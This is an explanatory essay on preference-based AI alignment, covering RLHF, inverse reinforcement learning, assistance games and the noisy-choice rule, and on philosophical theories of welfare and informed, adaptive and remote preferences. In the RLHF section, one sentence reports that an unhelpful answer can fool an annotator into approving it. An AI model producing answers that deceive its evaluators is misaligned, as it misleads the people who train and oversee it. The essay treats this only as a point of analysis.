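# Ill-Informed and Remote Preferences in Preference-Based AI Alignment

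## What it means to align an AI system with preferences

Preference-based alignment aims to make an AI system behave well by having it give people what they want, as far as their words and choices show it. Engineers use the idea in recommender systems, robotics and the training of chat assistants, and take much of its vocabulary from economics. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a simple example of how it can go wrong. A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller wanted to avoid such a layover but had not told the agent so.

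An AI agent can learn about a user's preferences by asking. In a sample conversation from *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for AI agents, Claude 4 Sonnet asks a simulated traveller about layovers. The traveller replies that long ones make them restless, so they would pay more for a shorter journey. But suppose the traveller wanted a long layover only because they mistakenly believed the airline would pay for a hotel. An agent that booked it would match the preference exactly, but the traveller would be left without a hotel room for the night.

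### Preferences, utility and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. It is a stated preference if the person reports it in words, ratings or answers to questions, and a revealed preference if an observer infers it from the person's choices. People often say one thing and do another, a mismatch known as the attitude-behaviour gap. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns against simply trusting the behaviour, because circumstances may have constrained the choice or the person may have traded one value against another.

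Ellis and Huang compared how much a person's past choices and written instructions help an AI agent predict what that person will choose. They had 267 adults in the United States choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted what the same person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. The model scored 65% with no information about the person, so neither kind of evidence added more than nine points. When the model wrote the instructions itself from the person's 13 choices, the score rose to 73%, which suggests that the gap came mostly from the difficulty of putting a preference into words. The study scored predictions against people's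 later choices, so it counted any mistakes in those choices as preferences.

Economists and machine-learning researchers turn rankings into numbers. A utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes the person ranks higher. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers use expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any ranking that obeys certain consistency axioms can be represented this way. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and the total over time represents how good the whole course of events is. That suits training algorithms, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wish to keep a promise is hard to express this way, because the value of today's act depends on what one said last month. The reward function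 cannot reflect this unless the description of today's state includes the promise.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A utility function records only a ranking, so linking it to welfare requires a further claim, that people's well-being rises as they get what they prefer. Li traces this claim to a tradition in economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts it for revealed preferences because he thinks satisfying them may be a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy.

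### Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a designer writes the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from a record of somebody's behaviour, assuming that the person maximises it or nearly does. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Alice shows her assistant how she booked past flights, and the assistant fits a weight to each of three features of a flight. The weights that match her preferences are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant infers 1, −5 and 2, which also explain the past bookings, and then books as though Alice liked expensive night flights.

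Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in learning a person's reward function and then acting on it. First, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function would end up seeking coffee for itself. Second, someone who is just doing a task is a poor teacher, because the quickest way to make a cup of coffee doesn't show where the spare supplies are. They proposed the assistance game instead, in which a human and a machine act in the same setting and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the machine a reason to learn the reward function and the human a reason to teach it.

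They illustrate this with a human who makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a machine that then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that infers a strong liking for staples from that choice will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, so that the machine infers that the two are valued nearly equally. What the machine should infer from a choice therefore depends on whether the human is trying to teach it.

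Assistance games were long limited to toy problems, because the machine has to plan while uncertain about the goal and needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, got one to work in the building game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10^400 structures. With a simulated builder, their assistant cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the structure itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. However, the game assumes that the player knows the goal from the start, which is more realistic for a house made of blocks than for a career or a course of medical treatment.

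Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has had far more practical use, above all in chat assistants. In the standard version, as *RewardUQ* (2026) describes it, developers first collect pairs of answers with human judgements of which is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class this as learning from stated preferences, since the annotators report their verdicts. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an unhelpful answer can fool an annotator into approving it.

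### The noisy-choice rule

People sometimes pick the option they like less, and a method that took every choice at face value would draw wild conclusions from a slip. The most common remedy in machine learning is a rule called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility. The number β represents the person's reliability. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows, they become almost certain to choose the best one.

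Take a traveller with two flights to choose from. The direct one has a utility of 3. The connecting one is cheaper and has a utility of 4 if the connection holds, but 0 if the traveller misses it. The traveller puts the chance of missing it at one half, which gives an expected utility of 2. With β at 1, the probability of choosing the direct flight is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1+7.4} \approx 0.73$$

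With the traveller's tastes unchanged and β at 3, the probability of choosing the direct flight is about 0.95. If the traveller, with the same tastes, put the chance of a missed connection at one in ten, the connecting flight would have an expected utility of 3.6, and with β at 1 the probability of choosing the direct flight would fall to about 0.35.

Preference inference runs the calculation backwards, from choice frequencies to utilities. An observer who sees the direct flight chosen 73 times in 100 takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), and gets about 1. That figure is β multiplied by the difference in expected utility, and the observer cannot separate the two from the frequencies alone. A careful chooser with a weak preference for the direct flight could choose it as often as a careless chooser with a strong preference for it.

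RLHF uses the same rule for its comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two answers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the noisy-choice rule for two options, with a score in place of β times expected utility. Training adjusts the scores to make the judgements people gave as probable as possible. If three in four annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people pick A over B, which can differ from how much good A does anyone. An answer that nearly everyone finds slightly more pleasant will get a larger score gap over its alternative than an answer that two in three people prefer and that would save them from a serious mistake.

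The rule also treats error as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people err systematically, for example by responding to how a choice is framed or by misjudging very high and very low probabilities. More data will average out random errors but won't remove a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

### What else a system could be aligned with

Gabriel separates six things that "alignment" might aim at, and finds something wrong with each when it stands alone.

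| Target | What the agent does | Main difficulty, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience: King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend things that are misinformed, irrational or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or severe discounting of the future |
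| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Somebody has to correct the preferences they observe, and a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | It leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values, and about who should pick them |

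The agent in the layover case followed an instruction but missed the intention behind it. Gabriel raises further objections to revealed preferences. Many preferences concern how other people live, and acting on those automatically could restrict other people's freedom. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone used to deprivation may have learned to want very little. He favours principles that combine several of the targets and let the user direct the system within limits that protect others.

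Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come at the matter from the side of current practice. They find four "preferentist" theses at work in it, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two:

1. Human behaviour is roughly the maximising of preference satisfaction, and a utility or reward function can represent the preferences.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
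3. A system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

They argue against all four as general doctrines, and would rather align a system with the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant. But they accept reward learning in narrow settings where people know how they weigh one thing against another, such as travel planning. The layover case is one of these settings. A traveller can have a definite view of how to weigh time against money, but the agent may never learn it.

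Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, uses both human feedback and written specifications. Annotators commonly judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a "preference" in the data may reflect whether an answer meets a standard rather than what the annotator wants. Li notes that developers also train on preferences that language models generate. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

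How an AI system is trained may affect which evidence of a person's preferences it follows. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's past choices and the person's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, an agent built on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang connect this difference with Anthropic's use of a constitution and OpenAI's use of RLHF, but the papers they cite for those methods date from 2022, so their explanation is a guess about much newer models.

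### Ill-informed, short-sighted and remote preferences

An ill-informed preference is one that the person would not have if they knew the relevant facts. For example, a traveller might prefer a long layover because they wrongly believe it comes with a free hotel room.

A short-sighted preference gives the near future more weight than the person endorses on reflection or at other times. For example, a man might resolve each morning to be asleep by eleven but still ask for another episode at midnight.

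A remote preference is about something that does not affect the person's own life or experience. For example, a woman in Oslo may want a beetle species to survive on an island she will never visit, though she will never learn whether it did. If she supports a conservation scheme without knowing that it would wipe the beetle out, her preference for the scheme is also ill-informed.

In such cases, we can ask whether the system has found the preference and whether satisfying it benefits the person. A score for finishing the task may measure neither. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) left travel planning out of the main comparison of task performance in *PersonaChatBench* because that task's original scoring requires the assistant to record a choice, while a traveller may need to keep comparing options or postpone the choice.

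The agent that bought the cheapest ticket failed to find the preference. The agent that booked the layover for the imaginary hotel did find it, but acting on it did the traveller no good. It is hard to say what would even count as finding the preference of the man at midnight, because his ranking of sleep and television reverses between breakfast and night. Ellis and Huang mention this kind of present bias as a reason why a person's true preferences may be unclear. The woman in Oslo can state her preference clearly, but if the beetle survives, she gets what she wanted without any change in her life.

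## Why satisfying an uninformed or short-sighted preference can fail to benefit a person

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle will explain why, and he will have acted rationally relative to that belief. But Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol. He concluded that a desire gives a person no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that doing it will satisfy the desire.

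Both parts of that rule apply here, depending on how we describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants it only because he mistakes the petrol for gin. If he wants to drink gin, there is nothing wrong with the desire, but petrol won't satisfy it. The second description is more useful to anyone trying to help him, because it separates an aim worth serving from a belief that needs correcting.

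Many ill-informed preferences combine a sound aim with a false belief about how to achieve it. According to the philosophy blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), wanting something as a means consists of wanting an end and holding a belief about how to get it. The blog discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's example of Lonnie, a dehydrated holidaymaker who wants a glass of milk, though milk is hard to digest and will make him feel worse. If Lonnie wants the milk in order to feel better, his aim is sound but his belief is false. If he simply loves milk, learning that it will make him feel worse gives him a reason to go without it, but doesn't show that he was wrong to love it. The traveller who wanted a long layover because of an imaginary hotel room also had a sound aim, a free night's sleep.

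In the petrol example, Gabriel's distinction between what a user intends and what is good for the user makes little difference. The man intends to drink gin, so an AI agent that tells him the bottle contains petrol serves both his intention and his good.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She may want this marriage for its own sake, in which case we cannot correct her mistake and leave her aim intact. Williams allowed for such desires too, since he thought people sometimes want something because they have not properly imagined what it would be like, and stop wanting it once they have.

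### Actual, true and fully informed preferences

According to preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that "satisfaction" here means only that the preferred thing happens. The person need not feel satisfied or even find out that it happened.

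The simplest preference-based account of welfare counts the preferences people actually have. One objection is that people often prefer what harms them because they think it will help. Defenders reply, as Fumagalli notes, that satisfying an ill-informed preference may frustrate the person's weightier preferences. A man who wants to drink from a bottle, unaware that it contains petrol, would much rather not be poisoned, so drinking makes him worse off by his own present preferences. The reply works in this case without speculation about what he would want if he knew more, but it depends on his having a stronger preference that drinking would frustrate.

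In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted the standard to remain the person's own. He thought that if we say someone wants what is bad for him, we can only mean that his preferences at some deeper level conflict with what he is now trying to achieve.

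Philosophers had developed similar ideas under the name of full-information theories. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's good is what he would now desire on the whole if he could foresee and imagine all the consequences of the courses open to him. Richard Brandt's test, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", by which Brandt meant vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out how such definitions grew more demanding. Something is good for me if and only if:

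1. I desire it.
2. I would desire it if I had full information about it and its effects.
3. I would desire it if I had full information about every life open to me, could understand that information, had experienced those lives, and reasoned well about means to my ends.
4. My fully informed self, contemplating my actual situation, would want me to want it.

If I want a drug but don't know its long-term effects, taking it may not benefit me, so a person's good can't be defined simply as getting what they want. Requiring that I be informed about the drug solves this case. But choosing between two films requires information about both, and even reading about both doesn't tell me how watching them would affect me. The definition therefore comes to require experience of the options too. That requirement creates a problem of its own, and Railton responded to it with a version in which the person's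 informed self gives advice.

### Whether anyone could know enough

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable. In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of choices. Some facts about a life are available only to someone who lives it, so an adviser who hasn't lived it will miss something. The adviser could instead live all the candidate lives in turn and remember each. But an adviser who remembers a career in opera cannot live the life of a fisherman who has never left his island and has no idea what else there is, because the fisherman's ignorance is part of that life.

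The order of the lives may also matter. A cottage may seem cramped to somebody who moves there from a palace but luxurious to somebody who moves there from a tent. If the adviser's verdict depends on the order, a theory of welfare has to explain why one order gives the right answer.

Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next, and so lives each one without knowledge of the others. But this adviser forms a separate judgment within each life and needs some way to combine them. Defenders can say that a suitable procedure exists, though in Gwern's reconstruction they don't specify it. Sobel, as quoted by Murphy, explains the problem by saying that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in our capacity to value things as we do.

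Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* by considering character. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) illustrates her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer one to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that such an adviser is impossible.

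Several of the replies that Gwern collects propose less demanding standards. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could know enough about a life without adopting its point of view. A commenter on the post adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we can conclude that neither life is better for that person. These replies seem right for most practical purposes, since a person can know that gin would be better than petrol without experiencing petrol poisoning.

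Norlin proposes counting only what the person is capable of knowing. But requiring too little information creates a different problem. Loeb (1995), as Gwern quotes him, warned in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that limiting the relevant facts to the science of the day would make a person's good implausibly relative. For example, cigarettes were bad for a smoker in 1900 even though no doctor could have told him that they cause lung cancer.

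An intermediate standard would include facts about the consequences of each option, whether or not anyone knows them yet, but not the experience of every possible life. That covers both the petrol and the cigarette cases. It doesn't determine whether becoming a monk or a soldier would be better for a young man who could do either, but there may be no fact about which is better.

### Advice from a better-informed self

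Even if a fully informed self is possible, its wishes may be of no use to the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self wants to tackle a hard problem, but this wish has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. Rosati worries that the informed self's wishes may not motivate the actual person. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs empathy that she lacks, so she may care no more about its wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of themselves would order.

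This is awkward for a theory that was attractive mainly because it tied a person's good to their own motives. Loeb says that without this tie, it is hard to explain why people should take an interest in their own good at all.

Railton's solution was to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances, rather than what the informed self wants for itself. The mathematician needn't want the labourer to pursue theorems, and a fully informed Lonnie, though not thirsty himself, can want the dehydrated Lonnie to want something his stomach can handle. According to Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton also stresses that facts about the actual person's dispositions make claims about the informed self true. Fumagalli reports that Sobel, though a critic, called this solution a step in the right direction.

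Shemmer objects that an adviser needs some standard for giving advice, and Railton doesn't supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about the neighbour's good. Likewise, if my informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for me, we should suspect him of a perverse wish to see me suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote their welfare, which is what the theory is meant to define.

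Shemmer then tries a requirement that doesn't mention welfare. The adviser may recommend only what he could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to somebody that person reasonably trusts. Suppose my informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He now wants me to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from my standpoint. His advice doesn't meet the requirement. Shemmer thinks this approach leads to the only coherent reading of Railton, but that even this reading doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

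Rosati makes a concession that may help Railton. She says we can give authority to the informed self as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want a better view. In reply, Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* goes further and counts a person's ideals among their present motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder than she is, an empathetic adviser reflects one of her present motives, but Rosati's objection still stands if the woman has no such ideal.

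### Preferences as evidence of welfare

If preferring something makes it good for you, it is unclear why the preference should have to be informed before we count it. A commenter on Gwern's post quotes an argument by David Enoch (2005) that uses the analogy of checking a watch's batteries. Checking them makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in checking the batteries.

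We can readily answer Enoch about preferences for means. Drinking from this bottle is a mistake by the standard of the man's own wish for gin, so we need no separate idea of what is good for him. Answering Enoch is harder for things people want for their own sake. James Griffin, whom Fumagalli cites for the informed-preference view, also held, as Shemmer reports, that it is only reasonable to desire what is good. If so, the goodness comes first and the desire responds to it.

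The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson conclude that preferences are only evidence of welfare. In the passage Fumagalli quotes, they say that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. The woman's wish to marry her sweetheart is poor evidence because she misjudges the match. A preference for giving one's savings to strangers may be fully informed and still be poor evidence, because the giver isn't aiming at their own benefit.

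Fumagalli raises two objections to Hausman's view that preferences can be evidence of welfare. First, he thinks it is hard to establish when preferences are reliable evidence without some theory of what welfare is. Second, the view applies to fewer choices than one might hope, since Hausman accepts that its conditions are often not all met. Hausman replies to the first objection that we already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives go better, and can use that knowledge without a satisfactory theory. Fumagalli counters that such generalities give no guidance in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree.

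Fumagalli himself defends a moderate theory that doesn't require complete knowledge or unlimited intelligence. He counts a preference as informed if a person can form it on the basis of accurate information and considerate judgement. How much information this requires can vary with the person and the choice. Some economists, notably Robert Sugden, object that we have no reason to think people contain an inner rational agent with neat preferences to be uncovered. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need one, and cites the method of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's choices vary with irrelevant features of the setting, Bernheim and Rangel leave the matter undecided unless they can show that some of the choices were mistakes.

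On Bernheim's definition, as Fumagalli quotes it, a person makes a mistake when he describes the options to himself in a way that conflicts with the information available to him, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Oddly, this means that the man who drinks petrol thinking it is gin has made a mistake if the label says "petrol" but, strictly speaking, not if somebody filled a gin bottle with petrol and left no sign of it, even though the petrol harms him just as much.

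Fumagalli also argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. This is plausible, and an AI system that acted on informed preferences would probably do less harm than one that acted on every request. But the argument only supports treating informed preferences as a good guide to welfare, which Hausman could accept. Fumagalli would need a further argument to show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

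### When the earlier and later self disagree

A man resolves in the morning to go to bed on time, but at midnight he watches another episode. More facts would not help him, because he knows from yesterday how he will feel at seven. He simply cares less about the next day at midnight than he did at breakfast. Harsanyi's third condition, a state of mind conducive to rational choice, would be useful if the man were drunk or furious, but he is neither. Calling his morning frame of mind the rational one assumes that his morning preference is the one that should count.

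There is some reason to favor the resolution he makes at breakfast, since he makes it every day and when no cliffhanger is on the screen. But he isn't a neutral judge then, at midnight, or the next morning. At breakfast he gives up nothing by making the resolution, while at midnight keeping it means missing the episode. When he wakes up tired, the pleasure is over and he feels only the tiredness.

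Fumagalli reports that Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo raise this kind of difficulty for informed-preference theories. They doubt that anyone can identify the rate of saving, or of discounting the future, that is best for a person, and they say that the correct weighing of costs and benefits is "unavoidably subjective". Fumagalli thinks they assume that how well off people are depends entirely on their own judgements. He adds that even when preferences vary, an observer can often set bounds on them. That seems reasonable here. Losing two hours of sleep every night could not be worth it for a driver who has begun to nod off at the wheel, though one late Friday night could be well worth it. Between those extremes, it may be indeterminate whether the lost sleep is worth it.

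Satisfying a short-sighted preference can fail to benefit a person partly because we judge welfare over different stretches of time. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman distinguishes how well someone is doing at a given moment from how well they fare over a day, a year or a life. The man is doing well at half past twelve while he watches the episode, but he could get what he wants at that hour every night and still have a miserable month.

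Later regret is not a reliable sign that a person chose badly. People regret sensible bets that lost, and when hungover they regret parties they would have been sorry to miss. Someone looking back knows more than they did when they chose, but they also see the choice from a different position.

A person's later approval of a choice doesn't prove that it was good for them. Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that a man who feels no regret may still not have acted for his good on the whole, because some kinds of conduct make people desire their lesser good more than their greater. He wrote that we count this change among the worst effects of such conduct, and that it is all the worse if the man never leaves that condition and lives until death as a "contented pig" when he might have been something better.

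A choice can change the preferences by which a person later judges it. Imagine a woman deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will rate her life 4 out of 10 and think that staying single would have been a 6. If she stays single, she will rate her life 7 and think that marriage would have been a 9. Either way, she will wish she had made the other choice. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that unstable preferences like these cannot supply a stable standard of welfare. He concludes that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about it had you never led it is irrelevant. On this view, she should stay single, because she would rate single life 7 while living it and married life only 4.

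The comparison assumes that the married woman and the single woman use the same scale. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends a view he also finds in Sidgwick, that comparing one person's satisfactions with each other can be as problematic as comparing two people's. Suppose that a man would rate the pig's life 9 while leading it, but a more ambitious life only 7, because he would sometimes fail at what he cared about. Bykvist's lesson, taken alone, implies that he should become the pig, because he would feel better about that life while leading it.

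Sidgwick considered asking what the man would want now if he foresaw everything. That avoids relying on his later self, whose judgment has been corrupted, but it relies on his present self, who may foresee the morning at midnight and still choose to keep watching. His regret would be more convincing if it held up under different conditions. If he regrets his late nights on workdays and on holiday, when tired and when rested, and even when he remembers how good the episodes were, he has much better grounds for thinking the late nights were a mistake than if he regretted them on one bad morning.

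### Adaptive preferences

Such a check will miss a preference that a person's circumstances have shaped thoroughly enough. In the introduction to their volume, Sen and Williams suggest that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. A person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never come to desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have fitted them to what seemed possible. Jon Elster's chapter in the same book, "Sour grapes", is named after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

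The fox might be wrong about the grapes, and tasting them would show him that. It is harder to say what would help a woman whose parents took her out of school at nine and who now has no wish to learn to read. She already knows that other women read and what they earn. If somebody explained how she came to lose interest, she might want to learn again, and information would have corrected her preference after all. But she might agree with the explanation and still not want to. Learning facts doesn't give a person courage either, as the example of the oppressive regime suggests. She may lack the experience of reading for pleasure, but a woman who had grown up with books would have different tastes and a different past, which again raises the doubt about whether an idealised self's preferences show what would benefit the actual person.

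Defenders of actual-preference theories cannot say here that she has a weightier opposing preference, as they could in the petrol case. Williams accepted a parallel conclusion about reasons. He thought that a person could have no interest in something he needed, even after deliberating, and without this resting on a false belief. Such a person has no reason, in the sense Williams was defending, to pursue it. Williams added that we are seldom likely to know that this is true of anyone. If a man persistently denies caring about his health and we still say he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well.

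Martha Nussbaum and some other philosophers hold that certain things, such as health, education and friendship, are good for people whatever they prefer. This view easily explains why the woman has lost something, but she can ask Loeb's question of why she should care about a good unconnected to anything she wants. On Hausman's view, we could say that she isn't a good judge of what reading would do for her, and so discount her indifference as evidence. We would need some confidence that education usually improves people's lives, but not a complete list of what is good for everyone. This wouldn't settle how much her indifference should count against teaching her.

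Not every adapted preference should be discounted, either. A pianist who loses the use of one hand and comes to love composing has adapted her wants to what she can do, and few people would say she would be better off still longing to play as she used to. The difference between her and the woman who left school may lie in how their wants formed, which Elster's subtitle calls "the genesis of wants". The pianist knew what she was giving up and worked towards something else, while the other woman was a child when her parents decided for her. Nobody could learn this history from a record of what the two women now choose.

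## Why satisfying a remote preference can fail to benefit a person

You meet a stranger on a train, and he has a disease that will probably kill him. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again or hear what became of him, but he later recovers. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, used this case against the theory that your life goes better whenever something you want happens. The theory implies that the stranger's recovery was good for you, which Parfit found implausible.

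The preference is kind, and you could hold it while knowing all about the man's illness and prospects. Requiring preferences to be informed therefore doesn't exclude it, as the philosopher James Griffin saw. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas, 2010) quotes Griffin's example of Leonardo da Vinci, who had an informed wish that humans would fly. The Wright brothers fulfilled it centuries later, but it would be odd to say that they did Leonardo any good.

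One explanation is that a benefit has to make some difference to the person who receives it. Shelly Kagan argued that a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing can raise your welfare without changing one or the other. The stranger's recovery changes neither. Lukas replies that welfare concerns how good a person's life is, and a life includes more than a body and a mind. For example, being in St. Louis is part of Lukas's life, though a perfect duplicate of him could exist somewhere else. He thinks that whether a person gets what they want is part of their life in the same way. This weakens Kagan's argument, but it doesn't show that the recovery benefits you, since many facts about a life are neither good nor bad for the person living it.

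### The self-sacrifice argument

The philosopher Mark Overvold raised a related difficulty in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980). He argued that an act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interest. But if a person's interest consists in whatever they most want to do, all things considered, then anything they do voluntarily and with full information is in their interest, and self-sacrifice is logically impossible.

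In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) discusses Overvold's example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has little money but a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish their education and live happily. The father gets what he most wanted, but he plainly gives up a great deal for it.

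Heathwood replies that a preference theory of welfare can rank lives by adding up all the satisfactions and frustrations each would contain, giving more weight to stronger wants, rather than by what the person wants when choosing between them. If the father had lived, he would sometimes have felt guilty about the college fees, but over the decades he would have got many other things he wanted. By this measure, the longer life could be better for him, even though he knowingly chose the shorter one.

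The same reply works for smaller sacrifices. Alice spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen instead of dancing with her friends. This can be a sacrifice even if she stays all evening and seems to want to be there more than at the disco. At the disco she would have had and satisfied new wants, such as to keep dancing with her partner or to hear the next song. Heathwood says we have to count those wants too, not just how much she wants to be at the soup kitchen while serving soup.

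However, Parfit had already pointed out that adding up satisfactions has a strange consequence. Suppose I addict you to a drug that gives you an intense desire for another injection every morning. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run out. You would rather not be an addict, but the thousands of strong desires you will satisfy outweigh that preference, so the sum implies that I have improved your life. Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which are about a person's life, or a part of it, as a whole. That gives the right answer about the drug. But the father prefers the shorter life as a whole, so Overvold's problem returns unless we leave out what he wants for his sons.

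Heathwood's reply also doesn't address the case of the stranger on the train, whose recovery still adds to your total welfare. The reply shows that a theory can count remote preferences and still allow for self-sacrifice, but we would need another reason to count them.

### Preferences about one's own life

Parfit's Success Theory counts only preferences about one's own life. He explained it with the case of a parent in exile who will never hear from his children again. If the parent simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, the death isn't bad for him on this theory. But suppose he worked hard to give them a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. He wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't, so on this theory his own life has gone worse, although he will never know it.

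It is hard to say exactly which preferences this rule excludes. Lukas points out that you could want to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which sounds like a preference about your own life. Parfit had an answer to this kind of rewording. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. Likewise, the stranger's recovery makes a new description of you true without being an event in your life. This answers the obvious rewordings, though Lukas doubts that anyone can give a workable definition of "about one's own life".

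Overvold's more precise rule counts a preference only if what the person wants could not possibly happen at a time when that person didn't exist. The stranger can recover whether or not you exist, so your wish doesn't count. But nobody can do their duty without existing. Barrett (2025) therefore objects, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, that on this rule a person who most wants to do their duty would benefit from doing it at any cost, which is awkward for a rule meant to make room for self-sacrifice.

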